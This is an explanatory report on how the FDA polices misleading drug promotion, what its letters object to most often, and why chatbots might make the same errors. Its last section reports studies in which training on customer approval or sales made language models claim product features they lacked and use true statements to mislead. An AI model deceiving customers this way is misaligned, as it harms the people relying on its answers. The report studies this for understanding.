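# What enforcement against misleading drug promotion predicts about AI-generated health claims

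## What makes a drug claim misleading in law?

Prescription drug promotion is the advertising, sales material and other publicity that drug companies use to encourage doctors to prescribe a medicine and patients to ask for it. The industry spent more than $24 billion on it in the United States in 2017, including over $18.5 billion on marketing to health professionals, according to Kalola and Dean (2019), in *The United States Food and Drug Administration and Prescription Drug Promotion*. Direct-to-consumer (DTC) advertising, which is aimed at the public, accounts for less of the spending but is more controversial. New Zealand is the only other developed country that allows it, according to Axios' *Trump plan could make drug ad safety warnings even longer* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that approves medicines, also regulates their promotion, mainly through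 its Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP). When OPDP considers a brochure or commercial misleading, it writes to the company to explain why, and the FDA generally publishes the letter.

Language models now write about medicines too. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. By predicting repeatedly, it can write new text on almost any subject, and further training turns it into a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which answers questions and follows instructions. The FDA's letters record in detail how human marketers mislead, so they are a natural place to look for errors that these models might make. Understanding the letters requires some knowledge of the rules that OPDP applies.

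### The label and the offence

When the FDA approves a drug, it also approves the drug's label, or prescribing information, which states what the drug is for, how to use it, how well it worked in trials and what its risks are. OPDP checks every later claim against the label.

Suppose the FDA has approved a tablet called Examplin. Its labeled indication, or approved use, is moderate to severe rheumatoid arthritis in adults whom methotrexate, a standard first treatment, has not helped enough. The label narrows this indication with two limitations of use. Patients should keep taking methotrexate alongside Examplin, and they should not combine Examplin with biologics, another group of arthritis drugs. The label also reports the trial behind the approval, in which 600 patients stayed on methotrexate while half added Examplin and half added a placebo. After six months, symptoms had eased by at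 least a fifth in 45% of the Examplin group and 25% of the placebo group. The label carries a boxed warning, which the FDA reserves for serious or life-threatening risks, about severe infections. It also lists severe liver disease as a contraindication, meaning that nobody with the disease should take the drug.

Misbranding is the offence of distributing a drug with false or misleading labelling or advertising. Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Misbranded drugs and devices*, a drug is misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading "in any particular", so one such sentence in an otherwise accurate brochure is enough. According to the law firm King & Spalding in Chambers' *Pharmaceutical Advertising 2026* (2026), labelling includes written, printed or graphic matter that accompanies the drug, and courts have read "accompanying" broadly enough to include emails, slide decks, websites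 and social media posts. Print and broadcast advertisements have their own regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 202.1). Both labelling and advertising must be truthful, balanced and not misleading.

What a piece must contain depends on what it mentions. A web page that names Examplin and its use makes a product claim and must also give the most significant risks. A poster with only a drug's name is a reminder and needs no risk information, but the FDA does not permit reminders for drugs with a boxed warning, such as Examplin. A leaflet about rheumatoid arthritis that neither mentions nor implies any drug counts as disease awareness, which the FDA's drug promotion rules do not cover.

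### The tests

A claim of benefit has to stay within the indication and rest on adequate evidence. "Examplin relieves arthritis" goes beyond the indication because it includes people with mild disease, people with osteoarthritis and people who have never tried methotrexate. "Examplin gets you back on the tennis court" lacks adequate evidence because no trial measured anything like that. Thomas Abrams, when he directed OPDP, described the standard in FDA's *From the manufacturers’ mouth to your ears* as substantial evidence from clinical trials or other valid sources. That is close to the standard a drug must meet for approval. For claims that are consistent with the label, Chambers notes, FDA now asks in its guidance for evidence that is at least scientifically appropriate and statistically sound, which leaves companies some room to use data not in the label.

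Comparisons with other drugs are a common source of misleading claims. The FDA does not typically accept a claim that one drug is better than another if it is based on two separate studies or on differences between the drugs' labels, because one trial may have had sicker patients or a placebo group that did better. If 45% of patients responded to Examplin and a rival's label reports 38%, those figures alone would not usually justify calling Examplin the stronger drug.

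Fair balance requires promotion to present a drug's risks with a prominence and readability reasonably comparable to those of its benefits, and in comparable depth and detail. A page for Examplin would fail if it put "45% of patients improved" in large type at the top and the infection warning in pale grey three screens further down, even if everything on the page were true. Risks and benefits do not need equal space. Kalola and Dean, who both worked at OPDP, describe balance as a matter of both content and presentation, so a company cannot fix a bad layout by adding words to it.

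Labelling can also mislead by omission. Under 21 CFR 1.21, a labelling regulation reproduced by FindLaw, labelling is misleading if it fails to reveal material facts. A fact can be material because of what the piece states or suggests, including by its design. "45% of patients improved" suggests that Examplin improved them, so the reader needs to know that 25% improved on a placebo and that everyone was also taking methotrexate. A fact can also be material because of what could happen to someone who uses the drug, as with the liver contraindication. FDA's *Rx Promos Webinar June 2024* (2024) lists the duty to reveal material facts among the requirements for all product claims.

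Net impression is what a reasonable reader or viewer takes away from the whole piece, regardless of its individual sentences. A commercial for Examplin might open on a woman who cannot close her hand around a cup, then show her kneading bread and swimming with her grandchildren, while a narrator accurately states that Examplin "may reduce symptoms". No sentence is false, but a viewer could still conclude that the drug restores people to health, when the label supports symptoms easing by a fifth in an extra 20 of every 100 patients. OPDP has recently relied more on this test, as Alan Minsk, Laura LaBrie and Grace Gluck observed in *Beyond The Fine Print* (Life Science Leader, June 2026). It is also the least exact of the tests, because careful people are more likely to disagree about what a swimming scene implies than about whether a claim matches the label.

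### Risks on television and radio

Drug companies spent $4.58 billion of the $6.58 billion they used to reach the public in 2020 on television, according to FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023). Television leaves little time to describe risks. A print advertisement must carry a "brief summary", which covers each side effect, warning, precaution and contraindication and often runs to pages. Air time is too expensive for that, and the regulations allow an alternative. A television or radio advertisement must include a major statement, which is a spoken summary of the drug's most important risks, and must either give the brief summary or make "adequate provision" for people to get the full label elsewhere.

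The second option has been in the regulations since 1969, but companies made little use of it until the FDA explained in 1997 how to satisfy it. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026) describes the method, in which the commercial points viewers to a website, a toll-free number, a print advertisement running at the same time and their own doctor. The 1997 guidance made it commercially practical to advertise prescription drugs on television.

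In 2007, Congress required companies to present the major statement in a "clear, conspicuous, and neutral manner" and left the FDA to define the phrase. The FDA's rule took effect in May 2024, with compliance due that November, and it contains five standards. The narrator of the Examplin commercial has to describe the risks in language that consumers readily understand. The major statement must be at least as easy to follow by ear as the rest of the commercial, so the narrator can't rush through it. On television, the same words must appear as text while the narrator speaks them, and stay on screen long enough to read. The text must also be in a format that people can read easily. During the major statement, the commercial can't include sounds or images likely to interfere with comprehension, which may rule out the footage of grandchildren splashing. The rule governs only how companies present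 the major statement, not what it must contain.

The Trump administration wants to go much further. On 9 September 2025, after a presidential memorandum on misleading drug advertisements, the FDA announced that it would write a rule to end adequate provision, which it called a loophole. The rule, now titled "Transparency in Direct-to-Consumer Advertising", is on the government's agenda of planned regulations, with a proposal due in December 2026. In mid-November Zywicki (2026), in *FDA’s Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*, still described it as in its early stages. After publishing a proposal, the FDA would have to take comments, typically for 60 to 90 days, before it could finalise the rule, and a court challenge is likely after that. Advertisers can therefore keep using adequate provision for at least some months.

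Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner when the plan was announced, complained that neither Congress nor the agency had defined "major", which let companies choose what to leave out. Opponents think the plan amounts to a ban. Levy and Wasserstein (2026), in *Coming Soon*, expect commercials to become so long that nobody could afford to run them, and Zywicki points out that the FDA foresees "a decrease or cessation of product advertising". Axios reported that the administration denies the change is a ban. The objection that seems hardest to answer is that an advertisement can list every risk and still communicate them badly. The FDA itself argued in a 2015 draft guidance on print advertisements that exhaustive lists make it harder for consumers to understand and remember the most important risks.

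### From filing to letter

Examplin's maker does not normally need FDA approval to run its commercial. The company does its own medical, legal and regulatory review, then files the material with the FDA on Form FDA-2253 when it first uses it, so OPDP sees many pieces at about the same time as the public. Companies can ask for OPDP's opinion beforehand, and often do for a new drug or a television campaign, but for most products this is voluntary.

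The filings are one of the FDA's few means of surveillance. OPDP staff also visit medical conferences and look into complaints, including anonymous ones. Many complaints come from doctors and pharmacists through its Bad Ad programme. The FDA says it has also used AI tools to search for violations since September 2025. A reviewer compares the promotional piece with the drug's label and the regulations. If the FDA upholds an objection, it sends one of two kinds of letter.

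An untitled letter describes the alleged violation and asks the company to stop. A warning letter is more serious because it also asks for corrective action, such as correcting the false impression the advertisement left, and threatens further action. The letters sent in September 2025 gave companies 15 business days to respond, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Begins Crackdown on Direct-to-Consumer Pharmaceutical Advertising* (2025). Companies usually respond by withdrawing the material, since both letters are meant to bring about voluntary compliance, and the FDA can later close the matter with another letter. If the company refuses, the FDA can seek a seizure of the drug or an injunction, or open a criminal investigation.

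One weakness of the letters as evidence is that each is an allegation by the regulator. Courts have held that neither kind is a final agency action, so a company cannot sue to have a letter overturned. The published record therefore shows what the FDA considers misleading, but that view has seldom been tested against a defence. There is some reason to treat the more than 100 letters of September 2025 with extra care. Centre directors signed the ones about consumer promotion, which OPDP's leaders or their counterparts for biological products would customarily have signed. Latham & Watkins, which writes for the companies that receive such letters, took this as a sign that the FDA may have vetted the allegations differently.

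### Whom the rules bind

The duties fall on those who sell the drug. The FDA's 2023 rule defines a "firm" as the manufacturers, packers and distributors of prescription drugs and all of their representatives, whether individuals or companies. This includes the agency that writes the Examplin commercial and the influencer whom the maker pays to praise it. A newspaper reporter who oversells Examplin on her own does not misbrand it, because she is not the maker's representative. Even educational events that a drug company pays for fall outside OPDP's remit if they are truly independent and non-promotional. Telehealth companies that sell drugs online are a harder case, and many of the 2025 warning letters went to sellers of compounded drugs.

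A general chatbot is usually in the reporter's position. When a patient asks it whether Examplin would help her arthritis, the company that built the chatbot neither makes nor distributes the drug and does not ordinarily act for anyone who does, so the answer is neither labelling nor advertising under the statute. If Examplin's maker put the same chatbot on its product website, the answers would be the maker's own promotion, and the maker would presumably be responsible for all of them. Questions about unapproved uses would be especially difficult. FDA draft guidance lets companies respond to unsolicited requests for such information, but it is far from clear that a question is unsolicited when the company has invited people to ask.

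The FDA's September 2025 plans for wider oversight covered "AI-generated health content and chatbot interactions", and in *FDA targets direct to consumer prescription drug advertising*, Hogan Lovells expects these to be among the agency's areas of focus. But the plans concern the promotion of drugs, and a statement of enforcement priorities cannot by itself extend the statute to a developer with no tie to a drug's maker. Other laws may apply to such a developer, including the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices and state consumer protection law. Whether a claim breaks the rules that OPDP enforces, however, depends on its source. "Examplin eases arthritis in nearly half of patients", with no mention of infections, methotrexate or the placebo group, would misbrand the drug on its maker's website but would ordinarily break none of OPDP's rules as a general chatbot's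 reply to a patient.

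## What have regulators' letters objected to most often?

The FDA began posting its letters online in 1997, and researchers have analyzed their contents many times since. Usually, two or more people read every letter from a chosen period, sort the objections into categories and check how often they agreed. These studies are good evidence of which errors the FDA objects to, but much weaker evidence of which errors companies make, because the FDA sees only some promotion and objects to only some of what it sees.

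### Counts from 1997 to 2019

*FDA Actions against Misleading or Unsubstantiated Economic and Quality-of-Life Promotional Claims* (Stewart and Neumann, 2002) is the earliest of these studies and covers the most letters, 569 from 1997 to 2001. It looks only at claims that a drug saves money or improves patients' quality of life. According to the summary of earlier studies in *Content Analysis of 2012-2019 FDA Warning Letters and Notices of Violations* (Mohite, Funtanilla and colleagues, 2021), the most common fault in the economic claims was an unsupported comparison with another drug, and in the quality-of-life claims it was a lack of substantial evidence.

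Kamal and colleagues (2009) examined every kind of objection in 249 letters from 2000 to 2006. They counted 806 violations by 107 manufacturers, more than three per letter. The three largest categories were lack of fair balance, misleading or overstated efficacy, and misleading claims of superiority over other drugs. Most violations were in printed pieces, sales aids and television commercials, while websites accounted for less than a tenth.

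The blog Eye on FDA keeps a database of 286 letters from 2004 to 2013, with more than 1,000 violations. Its author sorted 746 of them into seven main categories, and omitted or minimised risk was the largest by a wide margin. Often the company had named the drug, its use and some benefits without giving any risks. Some of these pieces were apparently meant as reminders, which need no risk information, but included too much information to qualify. The margin is partly due to the categories, because all faults about risk go into one, while faults about efficacy are split among superiority claims, overstatements and unsubstantiated claims.

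Kim (2015), in *Trouble Spots in Online Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Promotion*, counted all efficacy faults together and found them nearly as common as risk faults. The study covered 73 letters about online promotion to consumers from 2005 to 2014. Of the 179 violations, 58 concerned risk and 51 concerned efficacy. Another 34 concerned the indication, usually because the company had described it incompletely or broadened it to include more patients. The rest included 14 failures to give a drug's generic name properly and nine cases of promoting a drug or use that the FDA had not approved.

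Kim also found that the pattern depended on the medium. On drug websites, violations about risk (27) and efficacy (26) were almost equal. Paid online advertisements, mostly short sponsored links beside search results, had 16 violations about risk, 15 about the drug's name, 12 about the indication and only one about efficacy. A sponsored link has little room for caveats or elaborate claims. Many of the violations in paid advertisements probably date from 2009, when the FDA sent letters about sponsored links to several large manufacturers at once.

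Mohite and her colleagues examined all 102 promotional letters from 2012 to 2019. Of these, 52 (51%) cited omitted risk information, 31 (30%) cited misleading risk information and 29 (28%) cited misleading or overstated efficacy. Fewer cited misleading superiority claims (19), unsubstantiated efficacy claims (16) or promotion of an investigational drug (15). Websites had become the most common medium, at 27% of the media cited. Neither the types of violation nor the media showed a statistically significant trend over the eight years.

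The totals in these studies are not comparable, so the fall in violations per letter, from 3.2 in Kamal's study to 2.5 in Kim's and 1.5 in Mohite's, is not evidence of a steady improvement. Mohite's total of 153 appears to count each of four broad categories at most once per letter, since the finer list in the same paper adds up to 269. The periods also overlap, so a single letter from 2006 could appear in three of the studies.

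### The letters of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the FDA sent more than 200 letters about drug promotion, the most in nearly 25 years, according to King & Spalding's *2025 Year in Review* (2026). Most went to telehealth companies, online retailers and compounding pharmacies over unapproved drugs. The other 74 went to manufacturers and are the ones comparable with those in earlier studies. Ten were warning letters and 64 were untitled letters. Only five of the 74 were sent before 9 September, when the administration announced its crackdown on drug advertising, and 61 were dated that day.

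Of the 74 letters, 42 were about television commercials. The others dealt with web pages, sponsored links, media interviews, exhibition panels and branded backgrounds for video calls. Sixteen concerned material for health professionals.

The law firm King & Spalding's *2025 FDA Advertising & Promotion Enforcement Letters* lists the alleged violations in each letter, and the table below adds them up. A letter counts once for each type of objection the chart lists for it, so one letter can count in several rows. "Any objection about risk" covers letters that cited omission, minimisation or both. Quality-of-life and single-arm claims are subsets of the efficacy row. The last column counts each drug once, because some companies received two or three letters about the same drug.

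| Type of objection | All letters (74) | Television (42) | Other media (32) | Drugs (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any objection about risk | 51 | 31 | 20 | 40 |
| Risk omitted | 23 | 4 | 19 | 18 |
| Risk minimised | 36 | 30 | 6 | 30 |
| Any objection about efficacy | 46 | 30 | 16 | 40 |
| Quality-of-life claim | 13 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| Claim that a single-arm trial cannot support | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Indication or limitations of use omitted or obscured | 13 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
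| Material not filed with the FDA | 9 | 0 | 9 | 7 |

In a single-arm trial, every patient gets the drug, so there is no comparison group. The table leaves out three objections that came up only once each, such as not giving a drug's generic name.

Nearly every letter alleged that the company had made its drug look safer or more effective than the label allows. Twenty-four objected to the presentation of both risk and efficacy. Only one, about a commercial for the diabetes, heart and kidney drug Farxiga, objected to neither, and it concerned the indication.

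The pace has slowed in 2026 but remains well above that of early 2025. OPDP had sent 21 untitled letters by mid-July, a rate of nearly 40 a year (Levy and Koblitz, 2026). The law firm Covington (2026) counted ten untitled letters and no warning letters from OPDP in the second quarter. At least seven objected to how the company presented risks, and at least four to an incomplete or overly broad statement of the drug's approved use. At most three concerned broadcast commercials, so the emphasis on television in September 2025 has not lasted.

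### What stayed the same and what changed

Risk and efficacy have been the two main subjects of the letters for about 25 years, in proportions that have changed surprisingly little. Kim counted 51 objections about efficacy and 58 about risk. The relevant lines of Mohite's list add up to 77 for efficacy and 83 for risk. In 2025, 46 letters concerned efficacy and 51 concerned risk. The counting rules differ, so small differences mean nothing, but efficacy was slightly less common than risk in all three counts.

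The longer record shows little evidence that efficacy claims make up a growing share of objections. King & Spalding's lawyers describe an "increasing focus" on misleading efficacy claims, which may be true of the FDA's priorities in the last few years. The kind of efficacy claim has changed more clearly. Superiority claims were among the three largest categories in 2000 to 2006, and they drew 19 objections in the 102 letters of 2012 to 2019, but only four of the 74 letters in 2025 were about unsubstantiated superiority. The FDA wrote more often about commercials that implied complete relief of symptoms or a better life, and about survival claims from single-arm trials.

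Objections to quality-of-life claims have come and gone. Symonds and colleagues, as summarised by Mohite's team, found that 19% of 213 letters from 2006 to 2012 cited claims about outcomes that patients report themselves, which include quality of life. In the next period, 13 letters cited quality of life or similar claims, but 12 of them date from 2012 and 2013, and only one is among the 51 letters from 2014 to 2019. In 2025 the share was back at 18%. This looks more like shifts in the FDA's attention than a steady worsening in companies' behaviour.

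Omissions of risk outnumbered minimisation by 39 to 19 in Kim's letters, but minimisation led by 36 to 23 in 2025. Television explains the difference. A commercial has to contain a major statement of the drug's risks, so companies rarely leave them out altogether, and the FDA objects instead to distracting pictures or unreadable text while the narrator reads them. The rule that took effect in 2024 also gave the FDA specific standards to enforce. Outside television, omissions still outnumbered minimisation in 2025, by 19 to six, and in 15 of those 19 letters the FDA alleged that at least one piece gave no risk information at all.

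Objections to promoting unapproved uses have become rarer. FDAnews' *FDA Unlikely to Catch All Off-Label Drug Promotion Violations, Report Says* reports 42 letters about such promotion from 2003 to 2007. The promotion office sent about 119 letters in those years, so perhaps a third concerned unapproved uses. In 102 letters from 2012 to 2019, Mohite's team counted nine objections to promoting an unapproved use and another nine to broadening the indication. King & Spalding's chart doesn't put any of the 74 letters from 2025 in either category.

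Part of this decline probably reflects how the FDA classifies violations. If a company advertises a drug for "T-cell lymphoma" when the FDA has approved it only for certain subtypes, the FDA can call this a broadened indication or an omission of material facts. Thirteen of the 2025 letters objected to an omitted or obscured indication or limitation of use, and the problem appeared again in the 2026 letters. Letters have also cited economic claims less often, from 12% of letters from 2002 to 2011 to two of the 102 letters from 2012 to 2019 and none of the 2025 letters to manufacturers.

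### How the FDA comes to send a letter

The number of letters depends heavily on who runs the government. Nguyen, Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues (2013), in *Changes in FDA enforcement activities following changes in federal administration*, counted 850 letters from the promotion office between 1997 and 2011. The office sent an average of 122 a year in Bill Clinton's second term, 30 a year under George W. Bush and 42 a year in Barack Obama's first three years.

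The number of letters fell most sharply after November 2001, when the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, began requiring the FDA's Chief Counsel to review every draft letter. The promotion office sent 69 letters that year and 27 the next. Between the Clinton and Bush years, untitled letters fell from 114 a year to about 20, while warning letters held steady at roughly seven to nine a year. The letters from the Bush years therefore concern more serious cases on the whole than the earlier ones. The FDA said it was pursuing fewer but legally solid cases.

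Better behaviour by companies probably doesn't explain the fall. In 2006, a congressional committee rejected that explanation for the decline in all FDA letters, because inspectors were finding as many violations as before. There was also more promotion to check. Sullivan, Aikin and colleagues (2016), in *Prescription Drug Promotion from 2001-2014*, used the forms that companies file with the FDA and found that submissions rose across all media in the early 2000s. Mohite's team suggest that FDA guidance helped reduce the number of letters after 2011. It may have, but the number would fall whether companies complied more or the FDA enforced less.

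Staffing has been a constraint throughout. The promotion office had a budget of $9 million in 2008, when the industry spent $58 billion on marketing (Korenstein, Keyhani and colleagues, 2011, *Adherence of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals to FDA Guidelines*). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2006 that the FDA could review only a small share of the material it received. In 2008, it found that the FDA still lacked a system for tracking what it had reviewed.

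Politics also shaped the September 2025 letters, which followed the presidential memorandum on drug advertisements. The FDA's focus on television is therefore weak evidence of where the worst promotion was. The FDA also broadened its view of what counts as a company's promotion. In two warning letters, it held Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk responsible for remarks by medical consultants in a television special about weight loss. King & Spalding's lawyers saw this as a drastic shift, because the companies had not sponsored the programme and the consultants seemed to be speaking for themselves.

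Near-duplicates inflate the count for that day. The asthma drug Fasenra, the diabetes drug Jardiance, the psoriasis drug Bimzelx and the heartburn drug Voquezna each drew three letters, one per advertisement or interview, and the three Jardiance letters made the same objections. In earlier years the FDA sometimes covered several advertisements in one letter, so letters are not a consistent unit for counting. *Fair Balance and Adequate Provision in Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Online Banner Advertisements* cites a 2008 letter covering eight banner advertisements for one drug and a 2009 letter covering five for another. Duplication affects the total more than the mix of errors. Risk has a small lead over efficacy when every letter is counted, and the two are tied at 40 of 60 drugs when each drug is counted once.

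It is also hard to tell how consistently the FDA applies its tests. It objected to the pictures shown during the major statement in two of the three Bimzelx commercials but not in the third. The third may have been calmer, or a reviewer may have judged it differently, but the list of violations doesn't show which. The share of letters that raise a given objection also jumps from year to year. The Pink Sheet's *Substantial Changes On "Substantial Evidence" Citations By FDA* reported that all but one of the 2006 letters faulted the presentation of safety, compared with about 71% in 2007. With only about 20 letters a year, a few decisions can change the percentages a lot.

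Industry-side critics go further. The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns against restrictions on commercial speech, complained in 2007 that the FDA was judging promotion by a "we know it when we see it" standard. Levy and Koblitz, who write for a blog on FDA law, suspect that some of the July 2026 letters were filler to meet an internal quota. One letter objected to emails about an antibody that protects infants from the respiratory virus RSV. The emails referred to "RSV disease", while the approved indication is preventing RSV disease of the lower respiratory tract. They also stated the full indication. The critics reasonably argue that few doctors would have been misled, but the rule that accurate text elsewhere does not necessarily cure a misleading claim is not new.

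Much of what the FDA sees depends on chance and access. The other July 2026 letter concerned a video about an inhaled antibiotic, and the video's identification number suggests that the company had been using it since 2022. Complaints from doctors and pharmacists help, and Kalola and Dean advise enclosing a copy of the material, which is easier with brochures and web pages than with anything spoken. The GAO pointed out that conversations between sales representatives and doctors are especially hard to police because they can take place almost anywhere. Sales representatives account for three of the 107 media citations in Mohite's study. The letters therefore contain little about conversation, the form of promotion most like a chatbot's answers.

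Serious cases can also proceed without a letter. The FDA issued 42 letters about promotion for unapproved uses from 2003 to 2007 and referred none of them to the Justice Department, FDAnews reported. In the same period, the Justice Department settled 11 civil and criminal cases involving such promotion. The FDA took an average of seven months to draft and issue such a letter, by which time a campaign could have ended.

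### Samples of the advertisements themselves

Sampling advertisements directly avoids most of these problems, because researchers rather than the FDA choose what to examine. For *Content analysis of false and misleading claims in television advertising*, Faerber and Kreling (2014) randomly drew 168 commercials from an archive of national news broadcasts between 2008 and 2010, half for prescription drugs and half for nonprescription drugs. They identified the claim each commercial emphasised most, based on how often, how long and in what form it appeared, and compared it with the evidence.

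Researchers judged 43% of the main claims in the 84 prescription drug commercials objectively true, 55% potentially misleading and 2% false. A potentially misleading claim left out important information, exaggerated, expressed an opinion or associated the drug with an attractive lifestyle. In commercials for non-prescription drugs, they judged only 23% of main claims objectively true. The Federal Trade Commission oversees these commercials, and Faerber told Scientific American's *Study Finds Most Drug Commercials Misleading* that it is less proactive and less specialised than the FDA.

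The industry's trade association objected that the study's definition was too broad. Matthew Bennett, a senior vice president there, told Scientific American that general and lifestyle statements do not break FDA law. He was right that "potentially misleading" is not a legal finding, and the 55% is not a rate of misbranding. But the two standards have since moved closer. The FDA alleged misleading quality-of-life claims in 13 letters in 2025, and several of those concerned the impression a commercial's pictures left.

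Korenstein and her colleagues stayed closer to the FDA's rules in their audit. They took all the prescription drug advertisements in leading American medical journals in November 2008, removed duplicates and those that gave only a drug's name, and checked the remaining 83 against 21 items from FDA guidelines. To be fair to the companies, they set out to be slightly more lenient than the FDA. Fifteen advertisements (18%) met every guideline, 41 (49%) broke at least one, and 27 (33%) gave too little information to judge. None of the advertisements that received FDA warning letters in 2008 was in the sample. This suggests that the FDA sent letters about very little of the promotion that fell short of its guidelines.

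The most common faults in the journal advertisements also appear in the letters. They included references or quotations more favourable than the evidence, misleading headlines and pictures, and recommendations that extended a drug's use to the wrong patients. The letters object most often to how risk is presented, but in the journals more advertisements broke a guideline on efficacy than on safety. The counts were eighteen and nine, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

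Several things could explain this. The audit had ten items on efficacy and only four on safety, so advertisements had more ways to fail on efficacy. An advertisement in a medical journal must also carry a brief summary of the risks, which makes a complete omission less likely than in a sponsored link. Regulators may also cite missing risks more often because omissions are easier to prove. A reviewer can spot a missing boxed warning by comparing an advertisement with the label, but has to examine the underlying study to show that a claim of benefit is exaggerated. If that is part of the reason, letters overstate how much misleading promotion involves missing risk information.

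The audit also found shortcomings that would rarely lead to a letter. Of the advertisements, 58% did not quantify serious risks and 48% gave no references that a reader could check. Korenstein's team point out that an advertisement could satisfy every FDA guideline without a specific efficacy claim, safety figures or checkable references. The letters record departures from the rules, so they don't cover every advertisement that fails to tell doctors or patients what they need to know.

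Rates in studies from other countries vary widely. *Quality of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals*, a systematic review, reports four Australian studies that judged 31%, 31%, 16% and 8% of advertisements misleading between 1986 and 1994. In one study covering several countries, the share was as high as 50%, in Finland. That study used a different evaluator in each country and did not define "misleading", so differences between evaluators may explain as much of the variation as differences between advertisements.

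In Britain, the industry's self-regulatory body, the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority, rules on complaints after hearing both sides. It received 262 complaints in 2025 and issued 161 rulings, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Among the cases received in 2024 that went to a ruling, 58% resulted in at least one breach. The complainant has to prove the case on the balance of probabilities and either side can appeal, so a breach ruling is better tested than an allegation in an FDA letter. But the sample has the same weakness, because it depends on who decides to complain, and 27% of the 2025 complaints did not concern a pharmaceutical company.

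Those totals are not broken down by type of error, but some British rulings involve faults that an FDA reviewer would recognise. In July 2026, according to PMCPA's *Case ruled in breach of Clause 2* (2026), the authority ruled against AGB Pharma for leaving fertility information out of the prescribing information for a melatonin tablet. The omission misleadingly implied that there were no fertility considerations.

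Missing risks, inflated benefits and stretched indications turn up whether researchers start from the letters or sample advertisements directly, so the letters are useful as a catalogue of errors. They don't measure how common each error is. The FDA objected to missing risk information in 51% of its letters from 2012 to 2019, but those letters cover only the cases it chose to pursue. If an experiment found that a chatbot left out risks in half of its answers, that would not show that the chatbot was about as bad as drug companies. A fair comparison would need the same people to check a sample of companies' ordinary promotion against the same list of errors.

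## Why might a language model make the same errors as a marketer?

The letters help to predict a chatbot's errors only if the causes of marketers' errors also affect the chatbot. This could plausibly happen in four ways. A model learns partly from promotional text, it often has to shorten long documents, its developers may train it to please people or to sell, and its users may ask it for persuasive copy. Researchers have directly tested the effects of that kind of training and of persuasive requests. The arguments about promotional text and shortening rely more on reasoning about how models work.

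### Learning from promotional text

A model learns about a drug from what people have written about it. For Examplin, that would include the label, but also the maker's website, press releases, news stories based on them and the abstracts of its trials. Training rewards the model for predicting all of this text, whether or not it is accurate. If most sentences about Examplin call it effective and few mention the placebo group, the model will tend to do the same.

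Promotional text can be poor training data even when it breaks no rules. More than half of the journal advertisements that Korenstein's team audited did not quantify serious risks. *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (2025), which describes a tool for writing such claims, notes that a significant share of product advertisements lack adequate scientific citations. Research articles can also contain spin, which is wording that makes a result look more favourable than the data show, and a model could learn it from abstracts even if it had never processed an advertisement.

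If promotional text is an important cause of these errors, they should be worst when a chatbot answers from memory and less severe when someone pastes the label into the conversation. They should also be worse for heavily advertised new drugs than for old generics. But the training text also includes labels, independent reviews and the FDA's own letters, and a lawful drug website puts risks beside benefits. So it is hard to predict whether a model will overemphasize a drug's benefits or its risks.

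### Shortening the label

If someone asks a chatbot for one sentence on what Examplin is for, the obvious answer is "Examplin treats rheumatoid arthritis." That leaves out the severity of the disease and everything about methotrexate. Qualifiers are easy to lose because the claim reads as a complete sentence without them.

Human marketers have the same problem when space is short. The paid online advertisements in Kim's study drew many objections about risk and the indication but almost none about efficacy. The companies had a motive to leave information out, but the lack of space would have caused many of the same omissions even without that motive.

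If shortening causes the errors, a model's text should omit indications, limitations of use, comparison groups and risks, and omit more of them as it gets shorter. Giving the model the drug's label would not help much, because the model drops the information after processing the label. Shortening should also produce some errors that make a drug look worse, such as dropping "rare" from a description of a side effect. If nearly all of a model's errors make the drug look better, something besides shortening is contributing.

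### Training on approval, sales and persuasion

After training a model to predict text, developers usually collect ratings of its answers and adjust it to produce more of what rated well, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its weakness is that raters can't always check a claim. A patient might well prefer "Examplin works well for people like you" to "an extra 20 in every 100 patients improve". A marketing team gets similar feedback when it keeps whichever advertisement sells more.

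*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated shop. An assistant helped a customer who wanted a particular feature but could see only the prices of three products. The assistant had a table of features, which varied in whether it showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or had no entry for it. When the table had no entry, the small open model Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 21% of cases before training on customer satisfaction and 85% afterwards. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the figure rose from 12% to 68%. Multiple-choice questions suggested that training had made the model less likely to report the features faithfully, rather than confused about them.

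Training also increased paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. In the shop, paltering became the most harmful kind of misleading language, and its estimated harm to customers nearly doubled. It resembles what the FDA objects to when it calls a piece's net impression misleading, and it is about as hard to judge. Raters for Liang's team agreed only slightly about what was misleading. Across a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, paltering also increased much less, by about 8% compared with 58% in the shop.

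Training on sales had a weaker effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write pitches for electronics sold on Amazon and told them to stay true to the product description. Another model played customers who chose between pairs of pitches, and the researchers trained each model on the winners. In one version, they also trained the models to predict the customers' comments. The Llama model trained this way beat its untrained version in about 56% of contests, and human volunteers preferred its pitches at almost the same rate, in 520 of 925 choices.

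El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for deceptive pitches. The share it flagged for that Llama model rose from 2.28% to 2.60% after training. They report this as a 14% increase, but it amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. In two of their three runs of the check, the share was 2.54% both before and after training. The rise was clearer with a different set of simulated customers, from 2.44% to 3.58%. The other model, Qwen, also misrepresented products more often after training, although its sales barely improved. Some of the errors would be familiar to a regulator, such as when one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone although the description did not mention the material.

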